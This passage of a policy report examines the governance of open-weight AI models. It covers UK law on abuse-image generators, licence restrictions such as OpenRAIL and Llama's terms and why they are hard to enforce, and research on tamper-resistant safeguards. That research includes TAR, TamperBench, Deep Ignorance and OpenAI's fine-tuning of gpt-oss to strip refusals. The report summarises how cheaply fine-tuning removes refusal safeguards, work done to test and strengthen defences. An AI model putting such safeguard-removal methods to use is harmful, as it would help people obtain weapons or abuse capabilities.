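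This approach suits open-weight models because it works even if the original developer can do nothing. Each person who holds an altered copy is answerable for it. The offence also covers UK nationals and companies that act abroad, and managers who consent to their company's offence. A website that unknowingly stores such a model for a user commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it finds out, which gives hosts a strong reason to act on reports.

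In a May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government wrote that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. Publishing a general model such as Stable Diffusion would therefore remain lawful, with or without its filter. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to possess generators optimised for abuse for purposes such as testing what models can do.

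The offence may not yet be in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers choose when most of it takes effect. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. On 25 August the official online text of section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still labelled "prospective", meaning not in force. There are no convictions from which to judge the offence.

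Finding offenders will still be difficult. The same Act lets border officers require travellers to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it holds abuse images, and a scan then takes about 15 seconds. But the scan only recognises pictures already in a police database, so it would not detect a newly generated image or a model. The police would need other evidence, such as older images on the same device or messages. For a careful person working offline, the accountability gap that Hu and Rong describe remains, even though the law is now clear about what that person may not do.

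Other countries have gone less far. When the IWF reviewed the law in March 2026, no US federal statute explicitly banned the models themselves. A US district court had also recently ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. The European Union was negotiating a directive that could make it a crime to create, possess or distribute the models.

The IWF wants governments to go further and require companies to build systems that nobody can use to make child sexual abuse images. Its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, argued in October 2026 that the responsibility lies with the technology companies, as bdnews24.com reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). Lessig would recognise this as law working through architecture. A company running a hosted service could largely meet such a duty. For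 open weights, version 2 suggests that the duty would have to cover training data, and it would do nothing about models already in circulation.

### How much defaults matter

A filter that anyone can remove may still do some good, because most people never change the settings they are given. Solid evidence from other areas supports this. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees at one American company took part in a pension plan that enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of people hired in the year before, who had to sign up themselves.

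There is much less evidence for Stable Diffusion, and there seems to be no public count of how many users kept the filter on. Casper and colleagues think releasing such filters with an open model can be very valuable, even though they are trivial to disable. A business that wants to avoid sexual images has good reason to leave one on. IWF analysts have seen advertisements for paid courses on making realistic AI images of teenagers. Nobody would pay for a course if everyone found the work easy, so even modest technical obstacles probably stop some people.

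Most pension savers, though, had no strong wish to leave the plan, whereas people who want sexual images have a reason to get around the filter. They also do not have to work out how to do it themselves. A free program that many hobbyists used to run Stable Diffusion came with the filter off by default. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, require no knowledge of models at all. In a 2023 Spanish case described by the IWF, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the images. Boys like these probably do accept an app's default settings, but the app's maker chose those settings.

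If that is right, the people worth regulating are those who package a model for others to use, and they are often easier to find than its users. Britain has created separate offences of making or supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on these offences in October.

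## OpenRAIL and Llama: use restrictions written into model licences

Stability AI tried to use the licence for Stable Diffusion to set conditions for the people who package and pass on the model, without waiting for a new law. A licence grants permission subject to conditions. It does not physically stop anyone from breaking them, so it is not an architectural constraint, but it is meant to travel with the weights and bind whoever receives them. Meta took the same approach with Llama, its family of open-weight language models. If this approach worked, a developer would keep some authority over copies of its model that it will never see.

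### A list of banned uses that follows the model

Stable Diffusion's licence is based on one that BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote for BLOOM, the model that Petals volunteers ran. BigScience (2022) then turned the BLOOM text into Open RAIL-M, a licence that any developer could adopt. RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence" and M for "model". According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, "open" means that anyone can use the model and pass it on free of charge, whereas some earlier model licences allowed only research.

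An attachment to the licence lists what users may not do. Stable Diffusion's version bans uses such as giving medical advice or spreading false information to harm someone. Anyone who redistributes the model or an altered version must include the list "as an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the next user, but can otherwise choose their own terms. If someone breaks the rules, the licensor (the party granting the permission) may restrict their use of the model "remotely or otherwise", though in practice it cannot remotely restrict the use of a file on someone else's disk.

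Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is similar and keeps the main terms of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). People accept it by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model. They must include the agreement with every copy they pass on, display the words "Built with Llama", and put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they make from it. If they break any term, Meta may end the agreement, and they must then delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of California.

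Meta lists the banned uses in a separate document, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. It covers obvious crimes, but also spam, fake reviews, practising law or medicine without a licence, military and nuclear applications, and running critical infrastructure. Users are forbidden to remove the model's safety measures. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) thought that badLlama, the version without safeguards, plausibly breached Meta's licence.

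Other terms restrict who can use the models. A company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before a model's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The term first appeared with Llama 2 in July 2023, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. Meta applies the test only once for each model, so a company that passed 700 million users later could keep using the version it already had.

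The Llama 4 policy also bars people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, from using the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. People who only use a product containing one of these models are exempt. Meta had said in July 2024 that it would hold such models back from Europe because regulation there was too unpredictable. Nothing in the model file enforces the restriction, so a developer in Lyon who gets a copy can run it without permission.

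A developer can enforce any of these terms only if the breach violates a legal right it holds. It also has to find the person responsible, prove what they did, and want to pursue them.

### Does anyone own the weights?

Copyright is the most useful right for a licensor to hold because it applies even to people who never agreed to the licence. Copying a protected work without permission is normally an infringement, so a licensor can grant permission on conditions and sue anyone who copies the work without meeting them. American courts have enforced open-source software licences in this way, most notably in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008.

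Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably can't be used to enforce restrictions on model weights, because nobody holds a copyright in them. Their main reason is that American copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which does not make someone the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar.

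They also point out that copyright does not cover a procedure or a method of operation, and weights are arguably one of these because they specify how to turn an input into an output.

Courts protect a program's object code even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that this doesn't justify protecting weights, because object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights in any form.

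A developer could try to claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But the United States has no separate right in databases, and gathering whatever is available on the web involves little of the creative selection that copyright in a compilation requires. The argument would also help the authors and artists who are suing AI developers on the theory that models contain copies of their work, because it treats the model as a store of its training data.

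The software that runs a model has a stronger claim to copyright than the weights, but that copyright gives the developer little control because users can load the same weights in many other programs.

Two scholars made these arguments, and no court had decided the question when they wrote. In March 2025 a federal appeals court supported one of their premises when it confirmed that copyright requires a human author. The case concerned a picture whose owner credited a machine as its sole creator. A court could still treat weights differently if it found enough human choice in the design of a training run.

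Even with a valid copyright, a licensor might not be able to enforce the whole list of banned uses through a copyright suit. Henderson and Lemley note that such a suit can enforce only terms closely tied to the permission to copy. The licensor has to enforce other terms as a contract. A ban on giving medical advice looks more like a contract term, because it has little to do with copying.

### Did the user agree to anything?

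A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. This causes little difficulty on official download pages, where Meta and Stability AI ask users to accept the terms, because American courts generally hold people to terms they had reasonable notice of. But people regularly re-upload models elsewhere with the licence changed or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found that one outside website offered access to Stable Diffusion without showing any terms.

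Meta's Llama licence treats merely using the model as acceptance of its terms, but it isn't clear that a court would accept that for someone who never saw them. In January 2024 Meta lost a related argument against Bright Data, a company that collected public information from Facebook and Instagram. The court held that Meta's terms did not apply to data that Bright Data could get without logging in.

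The duty to pass the restrictions on should fill this gap by giving each new user a contract with somebody, but it is hard to work out with whom. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him online. He could not tell from the text whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser for breaking the licence, or whether BigScience could sue the company in the middle if it did nothing. He points out that Open RAIL-M obliges people to make the restrictions enforceable, which is different from obliging them to enforce anything.

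American developers face a further obstacle because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that simple contracts usually survive this test because they require an agreement and copyright does not. Many courts followed that ruling, but Henderson and Lemley describe a recent shift the other way in some parts of the country. Terms that forbid copying or competition are most at risk, though Henderson and Lemley accept that some narrow bans on harmful use might stand.

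### Who notices a breach, and who sues?

Companies that host their models enforce their terms. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then a US presidential candidate. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on others to report violations, and Meta's policy gives an email address for doing so.

Breaches are also hard to prove. A fraudulent email written with Llama may have the same wording as an honest one, and the text may not show which model produced it. Some breaches are so common that nobody treats them as breaches. Henderson and Lemley report that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice, although their providers' terms restricted such use.

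Even a developer that finds a culprit and has the evidence must decide whether a lawsuit is worth the trouble, and the RAIL Initiative leaves that choice entirely to each developer. Mitchell observes that a court can only take what the defendant has, which may be no more than a promise to stop. The harm usually falls on a third person, such as the woman in a fake nude image, rather than on the company holding the licence.

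As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. They thought Stable Diffusion offered ideal test cases, because its licences almost always prohibited the sexual images that people were making of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, brought the first major case against sites that made such images with altered open models. The August 2024 suit against the sites' operators relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which applies regardless of who owns the weights.

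The 700-million-user term is much easier to enforce, because very few companies are that large, their user numbers are widely known, they can pay damages, and Meta competes with several of them. A rule against harassment that covers millions of unknown people has none of these advantages. Licences therefore seem best suited to protecting the developer's business, the purpose for which Henderson and Lemley think the public has least reason to want them enforced.

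A legislature can require providers to enforce licence terms that they would not enforce on their own. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to build hidden labels into the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to require licensees to keep the labelling function. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the statute imposes the duty to stop, it applies even if the provider owns no rights in the system. However, someone still has to discover the change and find the person who made it.

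### The LLaMA leak and a Chinese military chatbot

Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, on terms that excluded commercial use. About a week later somebody put the weights on BitTorrent. Meta responded by sending takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies. A takedown notice is a copyright claim, and a website normally removes the material to protect itself from liability. If the person who posted it disputes the claim, the site can restore the material unless the claimant goes to court.

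According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. A lawsuit would have been risky because Meta would have had to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use in July 2023.

Reuters reported a more serious breach in November 2024. Researchers at Chinese institutions, some of them part of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and question answering. They had described the work in a published paper, so in this case both the evidence and the researchers' names were public. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its acceptable use policy. It could do little more, because the licence's main remedy is an order to delete the model, and a Chinese military institute has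 no reason to obey a California court.

Within days, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, although its policy banned military applications. The decision shows how much the rule depended on Meta's preferences, since a company can waive a licence term for anyone it likes without a vote or a hearing.

The same flexibility also makes licences easy to correct, at least for future users. Llama 2's licence forbade people to use its output to improve other language models. Llama 3.1's licence dropped the ban and required only that the resulting model have "Llama" in its name. The RAIL Initiative also invites anyone whose harmless project falls under a restriction to ask the licensor for an exception.

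### Terms lost between Hugging Face and GitHub

A use restriction can only influence people who receive it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often restrictions are lost along the chain that typically runs from a dataset to a model trained on it, and then to an application that uses the model. They compared the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face with those of 140,000 software projects on GitHub, where programmers publish code.

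In 35.5% of cases where developers built an application on a model, they dropped restrictive clauses and released their work under a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. Anyone who then downloaded such an application would see no sign of the list of banned uses.

The figure measures compliance with licence paperwork, so it should not be read as a rate of misuse. A programmer who leaves out a clause about medical advice may be writing a game that gives none. The study also covers only published work, which excludes private use and products that companies keep to themselves. Still, the licence is supposed to reach downstream users through the duty to pass its terms on, and developers who work in the open and could easily comply are neglecting that duty on a large scale.

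Much of this is probably carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype program that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and checks whether they conflict. They report that it can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. If GitHub or Hugging Face ran such a check whenever somebody published a project, many clauses that now disappear might survive. The check would not stop someone from deleting the licence on purpose.

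### Companies that read the terms

Defenders of these licences do not expect them to stop a determined criminal. The RAIL Initiative argues that restrictions deter people even when nobody is enforcing them, because enforcement is always possible. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat of legal action can work surprisingly well, but only on people who can be found and who read the terms knowing they are vulnerable to such action.

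Many companies have reason to obey a licence term even if its validity is doubtful. Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash were all using Llama by 2024, according to Nobel and colleagues. Companies like these have lawyers who read licences before engineers build on a model, and removing the model from a working product later would be expensive. Obeying the term may simply be cheaper than finding out whether it is valid. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because projects that legal departments reject leave no public trace.

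Companies that host models can also pass on licence restrictions. Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a page in the company's model catalogue, repeats the clause that excludes users based in the European Union. Microsoft is an upstream party for anyone who gets the model there, and its notice reaches customers who might never have opened Meta's policy. A licence also gives a host a reason to refuse or remove a model without having to write its own rule on every kind of misuse.

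Some of the benefit may come through what Lessig calls norms. Other developers can learn from a published list what a model's makers consider unacceptable, and a company caught ignoring it can be embarrassed even if nobody sues. Mitchell thinks a licence could do more, and would have it clearly require users to agree to the restrictions, make downstream developers enforce them and report suspected violations, and allow victims of misuse to sue.

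The present arrangement mainly burdens people who take rules seriously. Read literally, Meta's ban on removing safety measures covers a researcher who strips a model's safeguards to test how easily they can be removed. Henderson and Lemley worry about this chilling effect, and about policymakers who mistake terms of use for working protection. When the US government asked in 2024 about the effects of open models in sensitive areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta cited Llama 2's acceptable use policy. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, and developers to put more effort into technical measures.

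### Licences in late 2026

Several prominent developers have moved away from lists of banned uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 that August. Both are standard open-source licences that let people use and alter a work for any purpose if they keep certain notices.

Meta has partly followed them. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a model with 30 billion weights, released on 10 August under Apache 2.0. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, said the model had no commercial restrictions and was "markedly different from Llama". *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), welcomed the change from what he called the "janky" Llama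 licences. Developers dislike unusual terms, so those who can choose between similar models have a reason to avoid them.

Other companies still write their own licences. In April, NVIDIA (2026) issued its Open Model Agreement, under which it permits commercial use and modified versions and claims no ownership of a model's outputs. Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 adds one condition to the MIT text, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

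Meta set special terms for its largest open model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion weights and comes under a Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use it free of charge. Because the model can run on two desktop computers, developers can use it without a cloud company that might notice a breach of the licence.

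Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights. Muse Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, restricts users even less. Retraining that model to remove its refusals doesn't breach the licence, so any protection against this has to be built into the weights.

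## Safeguards trained into the weights: what tampering tests have found

A chatbot may give no help with making a nerve agent because it learned the chemistry but was trained to refuse, or because it never learned the chemistry. The difference matters when somebody retrains the model, as Muse Glimmer's licence allows. If the model has already learned the chemistry, retraining only has to change how it responds. Otherwise somebody has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable texts and more computing.

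Both limits are in the weights, so every copy of the model has them, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter was a separate program that users could leave out. Missing knowledge is more likely to last as a limit, because there is no hidden knowledge for retraining to restore. Researchers have tested both limits by tampering with models and measuring what they could do afterwards.

### What refusal training changes

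A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples that show helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones. Many developers also have people or another model pick the better of two answers, then train the language model to make answers like the preferred one more likely.

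This later training affects how a model responds much more than what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research that describes its effect as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain. A little more training on a related task can bring those abilities back.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI measured how completely further training could remove their safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that this training brought the larger model's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0%, while the model kept its scores on general tests such as one of advanced science questions. According to Casper and colleagues, outsiders have fine-tuned thousands of other open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

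### Rehearsing the attack before release

A developer could try to prevent this by simulating the retraining and adjusting the weights until the retraining no longer removes the safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried this on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using a method they called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

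They started with an ordinary safeguard that suppressed the model's knowledge of a subject, such as hazardous biology. They then repeated a cycle 750 times:

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps. (A step is one small update to the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)
2. The program measures how well the attacked copy handles text on the forbidden subject.
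3. It changes the original weights in the direction that would have left the attacked copy less capable.
4. The same update penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary text.

In symbols, if θ stands for the model's weights, the method looks for the θ that minimises

*a* × average of L<sub>resist</sub>(attack(θ)) + *b* × L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after simulated tampering. L<sub>resist</sub> is high when the attacked copy has recovered knowledge of the forbidden subject, and L<sub>retain</sub> is high when the model has lost ordinary ability. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each term counts. For biology, the researchers set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1.

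Calculating the third stage exactly would require tracing the effect of every original weight through all 64 updates. The researchers instead treated the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so they could apply a change calculated for the attacked copy directly to the original.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L<sub>resist</sub>. When it rewarded large errors in the attacker's copy, the model learned to produce huge errors for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words, worked better and eventually held back the simulated attacker through all 64 steps.

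"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports tests of a safeguard called TAR using WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not dangerous itself. Guessing would score 25%, and the unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. After tampering, models with other safeguards scored between 61% and 66%, averaged over 26 different attacks, while the TAR model scored 35.2%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

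TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR held up unevenly against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those in its rehearsals, but thought later work could easily fix this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) later used several case studies in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to show that evaluations of such defences "can easily mislead audiences" about their durability. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the defences they compared with their own because two studies, one by Qi's team, had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

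The same thing has happened to other defences. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but in other teams' tests the best defences resisted only several hundred steps. This is probably partly because real attackers can use attacks that the defenders did not rehearse against. Casper and colleagues suggest rehearsing against a wider range, but they also think that training after pretraining may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge.

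### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

Results were hard to compare because each team used its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine forms of tampering. The models had from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights and included five versions of Llama 3 with defences added by other researchers.

A grading program scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. Answers that complied and were specific and convincing scored near 1. For each pair of model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

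That last condition excludes attacks that wreck the model. When the team dropped the condition, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with every request but give a criminal little practical help.

Even with the condition in place, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave 0.88 and 0.93, so the larger models were no more resistant.

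The defended models did little better. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models themselves, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

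The defences were more useful against mild tampering. In one comparison, the team limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. This could matter to honest users, because the team also found that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken refusals. A law firm that adapts a model to its own documents might damage the safeguards without noticing. A defence that survives such accidents is worth having even if it fails against deliberate attempts to remove it.

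TamperBench covered only safeguards that work by refusal. It did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Keeping biology out of the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models from scratch and tested them. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights each, but the researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

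The main collection held about 410 million documents, far too many for experts to read. The researchers therefore filtered it in two stages:

- **A word list.** Another language model went through some 15,000 scientific papers on sensitive biology and picked out technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere, which gave a list of 6,178. A document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data. About 92% of documents passed in this way, and checking them needed only ordinary processors.
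- **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers discarded those that scored above a threshold.

In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, 8.4% of the main collection. In one test, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using the classifier let them keep more ordinary science. Building and running even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

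The researchers found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and the filtered ones between 34% and 37%. In a harder format where the models could not compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the most strictly filtered one scored 24%, no better than guessing. Filtering hardly changed scores on general tests.

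The team then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the sensitive biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps, to teach them what they had missed. The models still showed substantial resistance, under more than ten times as much training as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a forbidden topic. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Filtered models given the same fine-tuning still lacked the sensitive knowledge.

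This is much better evidence of durability than any defence against the removal of refusals has produced. But the researchers were attacking their own models, and they say other attacks would probably draw out more. The models were also small and weak by 2025 standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about background knowledge, which cannot show whether a person in a laboratory would have got useful help. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they may learn more from each example.

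### What the filtered models could still do

A model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

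How serious this is depends on how much an expert model adds to a search engine. Casper and colleagues expect models to offer limited extra help when a person can find the right paper, because the person can read it without a model. But human experts know better than novices what to search for, and the same may be true of models. The researchers know of no direct test of this in large models.

The weakness can also help legitimate users. If a word list removes harmless papers from the training data, the model will lack some ordinary virology knowledge, and the developer can't correct that in copies people have already downloaded. A vaccine laboratory can make up for part of the loss by supplying the model with the laboratory's own papers.

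Filtering also failed to prevent bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined a smaller model that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain into answering harmful requests than an unfiltered version, and it was easier to manipulate with some kinds of prompt. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply or an insulting tone, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

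The researchers also trained models on false biology, reasoning that a model that had learned false information would be harder to correct than one that had learned none. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the sensitive questions, perhaps because even false text about viruses familiarised them with the vocabulary.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

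OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had not gone through the same cuts. The two performed about equally well on biology, so halving those datasets had no clear effect.

This result does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model may still learn a fact from the half of the documents that remains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of them. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on exactly how a developer does it. They add that developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to compare them.

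The main purpose of OpenAI's study was to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

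In biology the model improved substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing requests and got better at using a web browser. On four tests that OpenAI ran itself, the altered model beat o3, then one of the company's strongest hosted models, by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. The altered model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

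The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of the altered model's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches. The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests, so the model's weakness as an agent, rather than refusal training, limited the damage it could do.

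OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the level its safety policy calls High, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level even after robust fine-tuning. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

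Comparing a release with what is already available makes sense for a single decision but can mislead over a series of them. Wallace and colleagues warn that many small advances could together make open models dangerous without any one release standing out, so they recommend also judging a model's absolute ability. They concede that a real attacker might do better than they did, for instance by adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

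These tests cover a model from August 2025, and nobody had designed its weakness at hacking as a safeguard. Open models have since improved a great deal and trail the best hosted ones by only a few months. Each new model therefore needs its own tampering tests, but few developers publish them. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tampering tests done before release.

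### The price of putting knowledge back

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a safeguard should be judged by how much it costs to remove. It cannot make an attacker spend more than the cost of training a new model from scratch, because the attacker could do that instead. *Deep Ignorance* gives enough figures to compare the two costs roughly. The computing costs below assume that either type of chip rents for $3 an hour.

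| Task | Published figure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train one 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch | 15,632 hours on H100 chips | $47,000 |
| Run the hostile training that the filtered models resisted | 17 hours on two H200 chips | $100 |
| Make the WMDP datasets and tests | More than $200,000 | More than $200,000 |

Training from scratch took about 460 times as many chip-hours as the tampering. A safeguard can raise the amount of computing an attacker needs only up to the amount needed to train from scratch, and the experiment tested the filtered models over a very small part of that range. Somebody who can afford $100 of computing can probably afford $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms and that a few thousand more would cost an attacker very little.

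They think getting the texts may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than getting the computing power. Their own hostile training used a ready-made collection of papers, part of the WMDP data in the table. They suggest that gathering good material could require expert help and cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and more if the material had to be truly dangerous. Casper and colleagues are less sure that the difficulty of getting data will hold attackers back. In any case, only the first attacker has to pay, because others can copy the finished dataset.

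The comparison looks different for a larger model. At the same assumed price, the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI spent training gpt-oss-120b would cost about $6.3 million. If filtering forced an attacker to spend even a tenth of that, the expense would rule out most individuals and small groups, though not a government. Nobody has yet shown that filtering would force that much spending, since the *Deep Ignorance* models were much smaller.

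An attacker can also download a different model, which is easier than tampering or training. Users who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 did this when they went back to version 1.5. Filtering one model's data achieves little while an equally capable unfiltered model is available, so the limit would hold only if the developers of all the leading open models filtered their data. They would also have to filter it before pretraining, because a developer that finds a gap in its filter afterwards may have to train the model again.

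### Which harms filtering suits

Biology is a promising subject for filtering because much of the worrying knowledge is specialised. The papers that contain it share a technical vocabulary that a word list can find, and most language model users never need them. In *Deep Ignorance*, the less strictly filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on questions from outside biology. Chemical weapons may be similar, though the experiment did not cover them. Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked best for excluding an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for excluding narrow scientific topics.

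Harmful knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge in computer security. A programmer checking a company's software for flaws needs to recognise the same mistakes an intruder would exploit, and both need to understand how ordinary programs work. Removing all of this from the training data would leave a developer with a poor coding assistant. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive hacking as an unsolved case for this reason.

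In the gpt-oss tests, the model failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly and struggled with its tools. Every developer is trying to fix these general weaknesses, so a later model could become better at breaking into networks just by becoming more competent at long tasks, without any more training on security. TAR lowered its model's score on security questions to 28.6% after tampering, compared with 46.4% for the unprotected model, but those questions tested what the model knew, not whether it could carry out an attack.

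Fraud and harassment require almost no specialized material that filtering could remove from the training data. A model that can write business correspondence can also write a convincing letter from a fake bank, because both use the same language. Refusal training can make a released model decline to help with such a letter, but the tests on gpt-oss and in TamperBench showed that people with the weights can undo this training with little loss of the model's other abilities.

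## Restrictions in chips: Nvidia's mining limiter and proposals for AI hardware

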